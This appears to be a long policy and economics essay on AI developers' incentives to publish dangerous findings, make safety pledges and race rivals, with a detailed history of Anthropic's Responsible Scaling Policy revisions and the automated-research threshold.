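This gives *x* ≈ 0.61, so about 61% of warnings trigger acceleration. Among developers with a dangerous finding, 18% of the advanced ones report it, compared with 28% of the rest. When a report would cost 3 to prepare, an advanced developer suppresses it, while a developer that is not advanced publishes the same evidence.

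Companies don't usually choose their research plans at random, but Ding gets much the same result by assuming that what B must give up to accelerate varies and that A cannot see it. B accelerates if it has idle computers, and doesn't if it would have to take them from another project. A knows only how likely each case is.

If the return from reporting is very low (1 or less in the example), there is also an outcome in which nobody ever warns, because B would take any warning as a sign that the sender was advanced, and would accelerate. Ding doubts that this silence would last. Developers without a lead have the least to lose by warning, and B should realise this and not read a warning that way.

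### When rewards for warning backfire

Governments might want to reward developers for warnings, since so many dangerous findings stay hidden. Whether such rewards make accidents less likely depends on how rivals respond. In the example, a project with a dangerous finding has a 10% chance of causing an accident that hurts both developers. A warning lowers this chance by three percentage points because defenders act on it, but if B accelerates in response, that adds four points. Warnings therefore reduce accidents on average only if B accelerates after fewer than three-quarters of them.

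Only 0.75 of A's return of 4 comes from A's own interest in avoiding an accident, and the other 3.25 is an outside reward. The table shows what happens as the reward changes. Each reporting rate is the share of developers with a dangerous finding that report it.

| Outside reward | Total return from reporting | Advanced developers that report | Other developers that report | Warnings that trigger acceleration | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
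|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.73 | 2.48 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 4 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 7 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |

A small reward helps because it prompts warnings that would otherwise be withheld. A larger reward also makes B accelerate more often, and beyond a total return of 4.95 the warnings do more harm than good. At a return of 7, B accelerates every time. All the changes are small compared with the overall accident risk, which is 3.6% in the example if nobody warns.

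A bigger reward persuades more of the advanced developers to report. This makes warnings a better sign of progress, so B responds to them by accelerating more often. That deters some advanced developers from reporting, until their share of warnings is 60% again. A regulator that looked only at the published warnings would see more of them, all true and from the same mix of developers, but no sign that the race had sped up.

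In this model, voluntary warnings always lower accident risk if the developer gets no outside reward for them. The developer pays to prepare its warning and loses business if B accelerates. Its only gain is a smaller chance of an accident that would hurt it too, so it wouldn't warn if it expected the warning to make an accident more likely. If there is an outside reward, such as publicity, the developer may warn to get it, even if that makes an accident more likely. So the result doesn't apply to the Mythos warning if Altman was right that it was good marketing. It also doesn't apply if a warning protects the developer's own customers while a rival's haste endangers other people.

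The case for limiting rewards also depends on how much a warning lowers accident risk and how much acceleration raises it, and nobody has measured either. If a warning lowered the risk by five percentage points and acceleration still added four, every warning would reduce the risk on balance, however large the reward. Anthropic's patching figures give some idea of the defensive benefit, but nobody knows how many attacks the patches prevented.

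### What a confidential channel adds

Suppose A can also report its finding to defenders in confidence, and B never learns of it. A confidential report reaches fewer defenders, so it lowers accident risk by two percentage points instead of three, and A's return is 3.75 instead of 4.

An advanced developer that reports in confidence gives up 0.25 but avoids a loss of 3 if B would have accelerated after a public warning. The developer does equally well either way if B accelerates after about 8% of public warnings (0.25 ÷ 3). If B accelerated more often, every advanced developer would report in confidence. Public warnings would then come only from developers with no lead, and B would have no reason to accelerate in response. So the share of public warnings that trigger acceleration falls from 61% to about 8%.

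Developers that are not advanced still warn in public, because they lose only 1 if B accelerates. About a third of the advanced developers that report do so in confidence. Altogether, 31% of advanced developers and 33% of the others now report their dangerous findings, and the cut in accident risk grows from 0.024 to 0.159 percentage points. Much of the gain comes from developers that never use the confidential channel, because B now reacts less to public warnings.

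By the same arithmetic, a confidential channel alone would cut the risk by 0.125 points. Allowing both confidential reports and public warnings is better because public warnings reach more defenders. It also makes large rewards less dangerous, because B's response depends on the difference of 0.25 between the two returns, and an equal reward for both kinds of report doesn't change that difference. The reward of 6.25 that made public warnings harmful would now produce more reports, and B would still accelerate after only 8% of the public ones.

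These results assume that a confidential report brings the same outside reward as a public one, costs the same to prepare, reaches most of the same defenders and never leaks. The assumption of equal reward is doubtful. If the 3.25 came from good publicity, a confidential report would bring none of it and would return only 0.5. An advanced developer would then give up 3.5 to avoid an expected loss of about 1.8, so nobody would use the confidential channel.

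Keeping secrets from rivals may be just as hard, because in AI some of the defenders are also rivals. Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business were all partners in Project Glasswing, and all three companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum alongside Anthropic. A company that makes both operating systems and AI models can't protect its operating systems without learning something useful for its models. A rival outside the group might also notice several software firms suddenly patching the same kind of flaw.

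Some of the model's other assumptions may overstate the danger of warnings. B can keep its pace or speed up, but it can't slow down, even though a proven danger might persuade a real company to test its own AI systems more carefully. The model also assumes that B can still catch up. If A's lead were too large to close, news of it would discourage B from investing, and advanced developers would want to publicise their progress.

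### Whether it is safer for rivals to know more

In Ding's model, one developer decides what the other finds out. Earlier models of technology races leave out this decision and instead compare races where competitors know a lot about each other with races where they know little.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity is how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

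The table applies their formulas to two races between two teams. Capability matters much more than cutting corners in the first race, and less in the second.

| Race | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability, even its own | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum capability 4, enmity 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Maximum capability 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

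Teams are always safest when they know nothing, but real developers have some idea of their own abilities, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. When a team knows only its own capability, it takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too, which is rare in the first race. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams that see they are close will cut their precautions to stay ahead, and close races are more common than races between two weak teams. Armstrong and colleagues therefore warn that more information can increase the danger. They also found an exception, shown in the second row, when capability matters little and enmity is low. Public information can then be safer, because a team that sees it has a clear lead has less reason to take risks.

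In that model the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They wrote about two states developing a military technology, but the structure is otherwise almost the same. If the two scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows without limit the higher score wins for certain, as in the earlier model. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 55% of the time if *m* is 2 and 65% if *m* is 6.

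In their main example, where enmity is high, openness is more dangerous than secrecy when *m*, which measures how much a lead improves the chance of winning, is above 6, and safer when it is below. Cutting corners on safety to gain a small lead is worthwhile only if a small lead is likely to win. As luck becomes more important, two evenly matched states that know each other's capability soon return to safer behaviour. Under secrecy, weak states know their own capability but not their rival's, and they change their behaviour more slowly.

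Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 Soviet leaders boasted about their missile production without proving it, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles fast, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Credible disclosure might have prevented some of that race. By contrast, anyone could verify the launch of Sputnik in 1957, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. The examples fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, so they cannot show how often openness helps.

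Openness can also help developers keep an agreement to go slowly. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh assume that a company's internal models become visible to its rival only after a delay. A longer delay lets a company build a bigger lead before the rival responds, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting. A developer that keeps its best models in-house for months may therefore make restraint harder to sustain, even if it never intends to cheat.

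Openness is most likely to do harm when rivals are close, a small lead decides the outcome and each company acts alone. It is more likely to help when a company overestimates its rival, when the gap is too wide to close, or when rivals are trying to hold each other to an agreement. The tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 suggest that leading developers are often close. It is less clear how much a small lead matters. Two companies with similar chatbots can both find customers, but a developer whose models speed up its own research might turn a few months' lead into a lasting one.

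### What data would test the models

Experiments can test part of the theory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This supports the idea that people take more risks when they learn that they are losing. But the race models predict this only for competitors who are close behind, and predict that those far behind will stop taking risks. If people far behind also take more risks, the case for openness is weaker than Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest. Players in an idealised game are also a poor substitute for a company with investors, lawyers and a fixed supply of computer chips.

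To test whether advanced developers withhold more warnings, researchers would need to know about unpublished warnings. Ding suggests comparing public warnings with complete test records that developers must give in confidence to an oversight body or an outside evaluator. If the theory is right, the unpublished dangerous findings will come disproportionately from the developers that were furthest ahead.

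A law requiring developers to publish dangerous findings could provide another test. In the example, 70% of these compulsory reports would come from advanced developers, compared with 60% of voluntary warnings, because advanced developers could no longer opt out. Rivals should therefore react more strongly to a compulsory report than to a voluntary one with the same content. The comparison would work only if the law was introduced for reasons unrelated to technical progress and did not lead developers to run fewer tests.

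Researchers would also have to establish what a rival would have done without the warning. For OpenAI, they would need its plans for training runs, computing power and launch dates as they stood on 6 April 2026, and any changes it made in the following weeks. They would have to separate faster work on more capable models from steps that mainly help defenders. OpenAI expanded access for security specialists on 14 April, a week after the warning, but this looks more like a step to help defenders, so the timing alone is not enough to count it as acceleration.

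## Why companies keep future choices open

A developer that knows exactly what its model does may still not know what it will want to do about it next year, because it can't predict what its rivals will release, what governments will require or how well its own safeguards will hold up. If it makes a binding promise today, it may discover too late that the promise was a mistake. Option value is the benefit of waiting to decide until more is known, and it gives even a well-meaning company a reason to promise little.

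### What waiting is worth

Economists have analyzed the value of keeping choices open in investment decisions. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982; journal version 1986) begins with a government that plans to build a canal through the Everglades, a national park in Florida. Even if the benefits slightly exceed the costs, including the lost value of the park, digging at once would be a mistake because it damages the wetland permanently. If the government waits, it can still dig next year, and by then it may have learned that the canal is worth less than it thought. The benefits should therefore exceed the costs by some margin before the government digs.

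The margin can be large. In the model, a project costs a fixed amount, and the value of its benefits fluctuates over time. The firm should invest once the benefits reach *b* ÷ (*b* − 1) times the cost, where *b* is the positive solution of

½σ²*b*(*b* − 1) + α*b* = *r*

Here σ² measures how much the value fluctuates, α is its expected growth per year and *r* is the interest rate. If interest is 2%, expected growth is zero and σ² is 0.02 (fluctuations of about 14% a year), *b* is 2 and the firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. A project that would only break even today is still worth 25 cents per dollar of cost, because the firm can wait to see whether its value rises and drop it if not. Waiting would be worth nothing if the firm could always get its money back.

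In *Investment under Uncertainty*, Dixit and Pindyck (1994) built a general account of business investment on the same two conditions, a step that is hard to reverse and a future that is hard to predict. They add that information improves with time but is never complete, so a firm that wants to delay a decision can always find something it still wants to know.

A binding safety pledge is like the canal in that a company can wait until next year to make one but cannot easily take it back afterward. This is less true of a pledge that the company may rewrite whenever it likes.

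### A pledge in numbers

A hypothetical company is deciding whether to hold back a dangerous type of model. Holding back brings it a benefit of 40, from a lower risk of accidents and the goodwill of customers and staff. Against that, it loses 10 if rivals also hold back, since everyone then loses a little business, and 100 if they do not. The company thinks rivals are equally likely to hold back or not.

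| What the company does | Result if rivals hold back | Result if they do not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledges now to hold back whatever happens | 30 | −60 | −15 |
| Waits, then holds back only if rivals do | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Rules out holding back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pledge leaves the company 30 worse off than waiting, which is the value of the option it gives up. The company doesn't have to be careless to refuse the pledge. It wants to hold back in half of all cases, but the pledge would also make it hold back in the other half, when it would rather go ahead.

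More uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. If restraint cost either nothing or 110, the average cost would still be 55 and the pledge still worth −15, but the value of waiting would rise to 20. A developer that can hardly predict what its industry will look like in two years therefore has more reason to avoid promises than a company in a stable industry.

### When it pays to tie one's own hands

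So far the example assumes that the company can observe its rivals but not influence them. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that giving up a choice can change what others do. He imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Once the seller sees the bet, he knows that the buyer will not go higher, so he can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

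A safety pledge might work in a similar way. If it raises the chance that rivals hold back from one in two to *p*, it is worth 30*p* − 60(1 − *p*), or 90*p* − 60. Waiting is worth 15, so the pledge is better only if *p* is above five in six, which is a lot to expect from an announcement. The threshold is lower if rivals are less likely to hold back without the pledge. If that chance is *q*, waiting is worth 30*q*, and the pledge is better if *p* is above (2 + *q*) ÷ 3. If a company is sure that nobody will hold back unless it goes first, *q* is zero and *p* only has to be above two in three.

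A company's pledge of restraint could lead its rivals to hold back too. Some may be racing only because they fear being left behind, and a regulator could treat the first company as the standard for the rest. But if the pledge is unconditional, a rival can also take the company's customers without fear of a response. Such a pledge does not leave the rival with only one sensible reply, as a house buyer does to a seller by betting a third party that he won't pay more than a set price. In one of the small games that Schelling analyses, a player can secure the other's cooperation only by combining a promise with a threat. He promises not to exploit the other if the other cooperates, and threatens an outcome that is bad for both if not.

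A pledge to hold back only if rivals do has roughly this form. The company can never lose 60 by making it, and the pledge is worth 30 times the chance that rivals hold back. If the pledge raised that chance from 50% to 60%, it would be worth 18, slightly more than waiting. An unconditional pledge with the same effect would be worth −6.

All this assumes that the company can see what its rivals are doing. Suppose that when rivals do not hold back, the company fails to notice with probability *m* and keeps holding back alone. If rivals are equally likely to hold back or not, the conditional pledge is then worth 15 − 30*m*. It is worth nothing if the company misses half the cases in which rivals do not hold back, and it is as bad as an unconditional pledge if the company misses all of them. A company that has made no pledge also needs to know what its rivals are doing, but only a company with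 a conditional pledge has to show others that its rivals did not hold back. Otherwise, they will suspect it of looking for an excuse to drop the pledge.

Schelling suggests tying such bargains to something people can observe, even if it is not what they care about. An employer who cannot measure a salesman's effort pays a commission on sales. Two developers could likewise agree on release dates or amounts of computing power, since neither can check whether the other is being "careful". Dividing a large bargain into small ones also helps. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided the other does, each is tempted to let the other pay first and then keep the money. If they give in small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment.

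### Why outsiders discount a sincere promise

A company may make a pledge sincerely and still break it later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a government that does not want anyone to build houses on a flood plain. It could announce that it will never build flood defences there. But if people build the houses anyway, the government's best choice is then to protect them. People expect this, so they build, and the government pays for the defences. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is best in advance but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

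In *Rules versus Discretion*, Barro (1984) stresses that even an intelligent and benevolent policymaker needs some way to make binding promises, because otherwise people will predict what that policymaker will later find best. He notes that a promise to do whatever seems best at the time is easy to enforce.

In the example, an unconditional pledge requires the company to hold back even when rivals have gone ahead. Keeping the pledge in that case leaves the company 60 worse off on balance. Unless breaking it would do more than 60 in damage, through fines, lost customers or departing staff, outsiders should expect the company to break it. They would then expect the company to hold back only if rivals do, as they would if it had made no pledge.

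A moderate penalty can be worse for the company than none. If the penalty for breaking the pledge is 30, the company still breaks it when rivals go ahead. The pledge is then worth 0 on average, compared with 15 for waiting. This helps explain why a company might prefer vague language, which reduces a penalty that would hurt the company without changing anyone's behaviour.

Outside enforcement can make a company's promises credible. Schelling notes that corporations' legal right to be sued allows them to borrow money and sign contracts. Nobody would lend to a company that could not be taken to court. Most AI safety pledges have no comparable enforcement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes that companies cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without outside enforcement, even if they intend to.

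Reputation can also give developers some reason to keep their promises. A government that defaults on its debts will find it harder to borrow again, and a developer that breaks a pledge will find it harder to convince people of the next one. Barro finds that reputation restrains policymakers less the more heavily they discount the future. This is a particular problem in AI because some executives believe the next few years will decide who leads the industry. If they are right, having a good reputation in ten years may not seem very valuable.

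### Private flexibility and the public interest

The figures above count only what matters to the company. Suppose holding back also prevents harm worth 80 to other people, whatever rivals do. With that benefit included, the unconditional pledge is worth 65 and waiting is worth 55, but the company would still choose to wait. Some of the company's loss may also not be a loss to society, because customers who leave for a rival still get a product.

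But one developer's restraint may not protect anyone if others release similar models. If the benefit of 80 arises only when rivals hold back too, the unconditional pledge is worth 25 and waiting is still worth 55. The public-interest case for one company holding back alone therefore depends heavily on whether the danger comes from its model or from the whole industry. A developer that has a dangerous capability well before anyone else can prevent harm by itself, at least for a time, but one that is a few weeks ahead can do much less.

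Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974, as *Metis AI* (2026) recounts, that when a decision is irreversible and its effects are uncertain, it is valuable to keep the ability to act differently later. This reasoning makes a company slow to make pledges, which are hard to reverse. It can also make the public want the company to be slow to release a model, because a release may be hard to reverse too. Once a developer has put a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, on the internet, nobody can recall the copies.

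Letting developers change their minds can also serve the public, because a rule written early may target the wrong thing. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky explains why it is hard to specify in advance when a model has become dangerous. A model that fails a test of weapons knowledge may pass when someone prompts it more skilfully or gives it better tools, and one that passes may have memorised similar questions. A company that had permanently committed to acting on one particular test might delay a harmless model or release a dangerous one. Karnofsky's primer favours commitments that apply only if a model reaches a stated capability. People who think the danger is close and people who think it will never come can both accept such a rule, since the second group expects it to require little more than testing.

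*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that by the time people properly understand what AI systems can do and how they affect the world, it may be too late to intervene. The paper therefore recommends flexible rules that governments can introduce early and revise quickly, rather than waiting for better knowledge before making any rules.

The main objection to flexibility is that the companies using it judge their own conduct. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), frontier developers define what safety means, test whether they meet their own definition and interpret the results, and they do not have to justify their decisions to any outside body. Such a company can change a rule because it has learned something or because the rule has become expensive, and it may not know which reason mattered more. Barro sees the same weakness in monetary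 policy. A rule that allows exceptions for emergencies can be better than a rigid one, but a government will be inclined to call its failures emergencies, and outsiders cannot easily tell the difference. He would limit exceptions to well-defined events such as major wars.

Barro's example is the gold standard, under which governments promised to exchange money for a fixed amount of gold. They often suspended it in wartime and later returned to it at the old rate, and he thinks the return probably helped to enforce the rule. Similarly, a developer that suspends a pledge because a rival has not matched it could state the conditions for reinstating the pledge and let someone outside the company decide whether they have been met. The developer could still adapt, but it would no longer be the only judge of its reasons.

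### What makes a choice expensive to give up

Competition gives companies reason to invest sooner but also to avoid promising delays. Under McDonald and Siegel's formula, a firm with no rivals should wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. If the firm expects the benefits to shrink by 5% a year as competitors arrive, it should invest when they reach 1.19 times the cost. If instead there is a 10% chance each year that someone else's invention will make the project worthless, it should invest at 1.33 times the cost. A developer that fears being overtaken therefore has reason to build and launch quickly. A promise to delay a launch would also hurt it more, so it is consistent for the developer to rush products and avoid such promises.

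Fear of falling behind has affected at least one policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic justified the February 2026 changes to its safety framework mainly by arguing that it would fall behind if it slowed down while others did not.

If the loss from holding back alone rises from 100 to 200 in the worked example, the value of the unconditional pledge falls from −15 to −65. Waiting is still worth 15, because a company that waits avoids that loss. The pledge would now be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of rivals' restraint above 92%.

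Investors can raise the cost of a pledge because they pay for growth that has not happened yet. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in June 2026, when the company filed confidentially for a possible stock market listing to raise more cash. If a pledge made investors think the company was worth 1% less, its owners would lose about $8.5 billion on paper. OpenAI also kept its own options open. It had made no final decision on when to list, according to Wehner (2026) in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, and a confidential filing is easier to abandon than a listing.

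Anthropic's warnings to investors also leave its choices open, because none of them obliges the company to prevent the risks it describes. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section of the company's October 2026 filing is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else.

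None of this proves that shareholders have made either company less careful. A disaster would hurt shareholders too, and some may, like lenders, prefer a company that has made binding commitments. But an investor who owns shares for two years gets the full benefit of a successful launch and may sell before any harm appears.

Large fixed investments also make companies reluctant to commit to a pause. If a company with sales of 100 can cut 60 of its costs when it stops selling, a pause costs it 40. If it has already agreed to pay that 60 for data centres and electricity, a pause costs it the full 100. The amount at stake also grows after a company makes a pledge. If development costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, a pledge that falls due after two years will apply to a model about 12 times as expensive as the one the company had in mind when it made the pledge.

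These obligations can also remove the option the company thinks it is keeping. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how businesses adopt AI, repeats a caution from management research that waiting counts as an option only if the possible loss is limited and there is a real choice to make later. A developer that delays a decision on whether to hold back, while signing contracts for computing power and promising investors the revenue to pay for it, may no longer be able to afford to hold back even if its rivals do.

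## What happened to safety pledges when they became costly

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind, and in February 2026 it withdrew the promise. Both the company and its critics have explained their reasoning at length, which makes this an unusually clear example of what happens to a pledge as the time to keep it approaches.

### The promise and its exits

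Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined "AI Safety Levels", sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. As GovAI explains, the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), quotes Anthropic's commitment to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards.

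Anthropic could always revise the policy. The second version also had a fallback, clause 7.1.7, in case another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, because its models would add little to the danger. If it did, it would admit how high the overall risk was, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to act.

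Anthropic loosened some details well before 2026. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, and admitted to a few lapses under the old rules, such as finishing one round three days late. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. In May 2025 it decided that its third level of security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, and it put that level into effect the same month. It reasoned that the main danger at this level was many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick for bypassing the safeguards than from theft. That may well be right, but it is hard to hold a company to its commitments when it redefines adequate security just as the requirement starts to apply.

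### What replaced it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

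| Question | Before February 2026 | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if safeguards are not ready? | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Anthropic explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks |
| What does the company plan to achieve? | The safeguards it thinks would keep risk acceptable | Goals it considers ambitious but achievable |
| What about stricter safeguards? | It may lower its requirements if a rival goes ahead without them | It recommends them to the whole industry, but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |

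Anthropic publishes its goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report on its models, including some that it uses only internally. Outsiders must review some of these reports. If Anthropic thinks a model poses a significant risk, it must say so, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to the risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also kept a few commitments that depend on what rivals do.

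Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company may still pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.4, from July 2026, was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December.

### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. He says he never expected the policies to lead to a long voluntary pause. They were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks.

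Karnofsky thinks the old policy succeeded where its targets were hard but reachable. To meet the third safety level, Anthropic had to stop users from tricking its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. This required filters, changes to production systems, rules for exemptions and agreements with the firms that resell the models, so many teams with other priorities had to cooperate. He doubts they would have done so without the policy.

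The next levels were generally understood to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers, and the company's leaders thought its models might well reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such security in that time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same. Staff could then either pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

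The prospect of a pause also affected how Anthropic judged its models. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its own rules would force it to pause, at enormous cost and, in Karnofsky's view, with little benefit to the public. He felt great pressure to conclude that the models had not crossed the threshold, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

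The cost of admitting that a model is dangerous could distort a company's otherwise honest assessment. Suppose a company will lose 100 if it denies that its model has a dangerous ability and turns out to be wrong. If admitting the ability means spending 20 on extra safeguards, the company does better to admit it once it thinks the ability is at least 20% likely. If the admission triggers a halt that costs 90, the company does better to keep denying until it is 90% sure. The same test results could therefore lead to an admission in the first case and a denial in the second. Without the halt, the company will admit the danger sooner, but the admission will also do less to contain it.

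Karnofsky also opposes automatic pauses because there may be a long period when a company cannot show that a model is safe and nobody can show that it is dangerous. Anthropic applied its third safety level in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial and other efforts, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky argues that a developer pausing in such a period would look alarmist and that some rivals would see the pause as an opportunity.

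### A threshold crossed after the penalty had gone

Anthropic's conduct since then is a partial test of this argument. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it sees or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, plausibly due in large part to automated research. Doubling means two years' normal progress in one. If a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind the models by 9, a year at double the pace multiplies it by 81.

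On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it dropped the old policy, Anthropic said its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier, lower research threshold. But it also said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Karnofsky worried about this kind of judgement.

By August, Anthropic was reporting under its new policy that research had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the Risk Report, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations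 leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

On 9 November Anthropic wrote that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold by itself. The next day, in an amended filing for its share sale, it told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

Once crossing a line of this kind no longer forced Anthropic to stop, the company announced that it had crossed one, as one would expect from Karnofsky's argument. But it made the announcement in a document for investors, who can sue over misleading statements, so it had a strong reason to be candid under any safety policy. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

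The company had also kept adjusting the definition. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up the company's research but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace constant. It explained that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace would not suggest. The reason is sensible, but the change shows that removing the automatic pause did not settle what counts as meeting the threshold.

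Outsiders cannot fully check the judgement either. METR had extensive access for a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk.

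### Holding back without a promise

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the training delay, and that it had allowed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

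No published rule required Anthropic to delay. A month earlier, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded from the company's share-sale documents that it would not slow down on its own, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The delay is evidence against that conclusion, and against the wider fear that a developer without a binding pledge will never give up anything. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and could have ended it at any time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

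Amodei also made a new promise that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Competition probably explains much of why Anthropic, acting alone, committed to less, although Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment and says they may increase. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is scathing about the offer in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of models to reach its most dangerous stage, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days.

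### People who had relied on the promise

Mowshowitz objects that other people had acted on Anthropic's promise before the company withdrew it. Some had relied on it when choosing where to work or how far to support the company, and many who feared AI had accepted Anthropic's rapid development of it as long as the company was bound to stop when safeguards fell behind. He thinks the withdrawal makes it harder for anyone, including other developers and governments, to trust the next commitment. He does not argue that Anthropic should have kept a bad rule just because it had promised to, and he prefers an open withdrawal to a quiet breach later.

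The best evidence is what Anthropic's staff told people. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, says employees assured him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In one public exchange, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger has since maintained that he was describing the conditions as they stood, not promising that they would never change.

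Anthropic's defenders can point out that the text of its pledge always allowed revision. This answers the charge that the company broke a contract, but it could still have misled people. Karnofsky himself accepts that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for this impression. Anthropic also benefited from it, for instance when recruiting people who worried about AI.

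The new policy also went beyond the old fallback, clause 7.1.7, which applied only if another developer had reached the dangerous capability first, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The new policy allows Anthropic to be the first to reach it. Mowshowitz argues that a company whose restraint depends on others should say so from the start, which would also give the others a clearer reason to join in.

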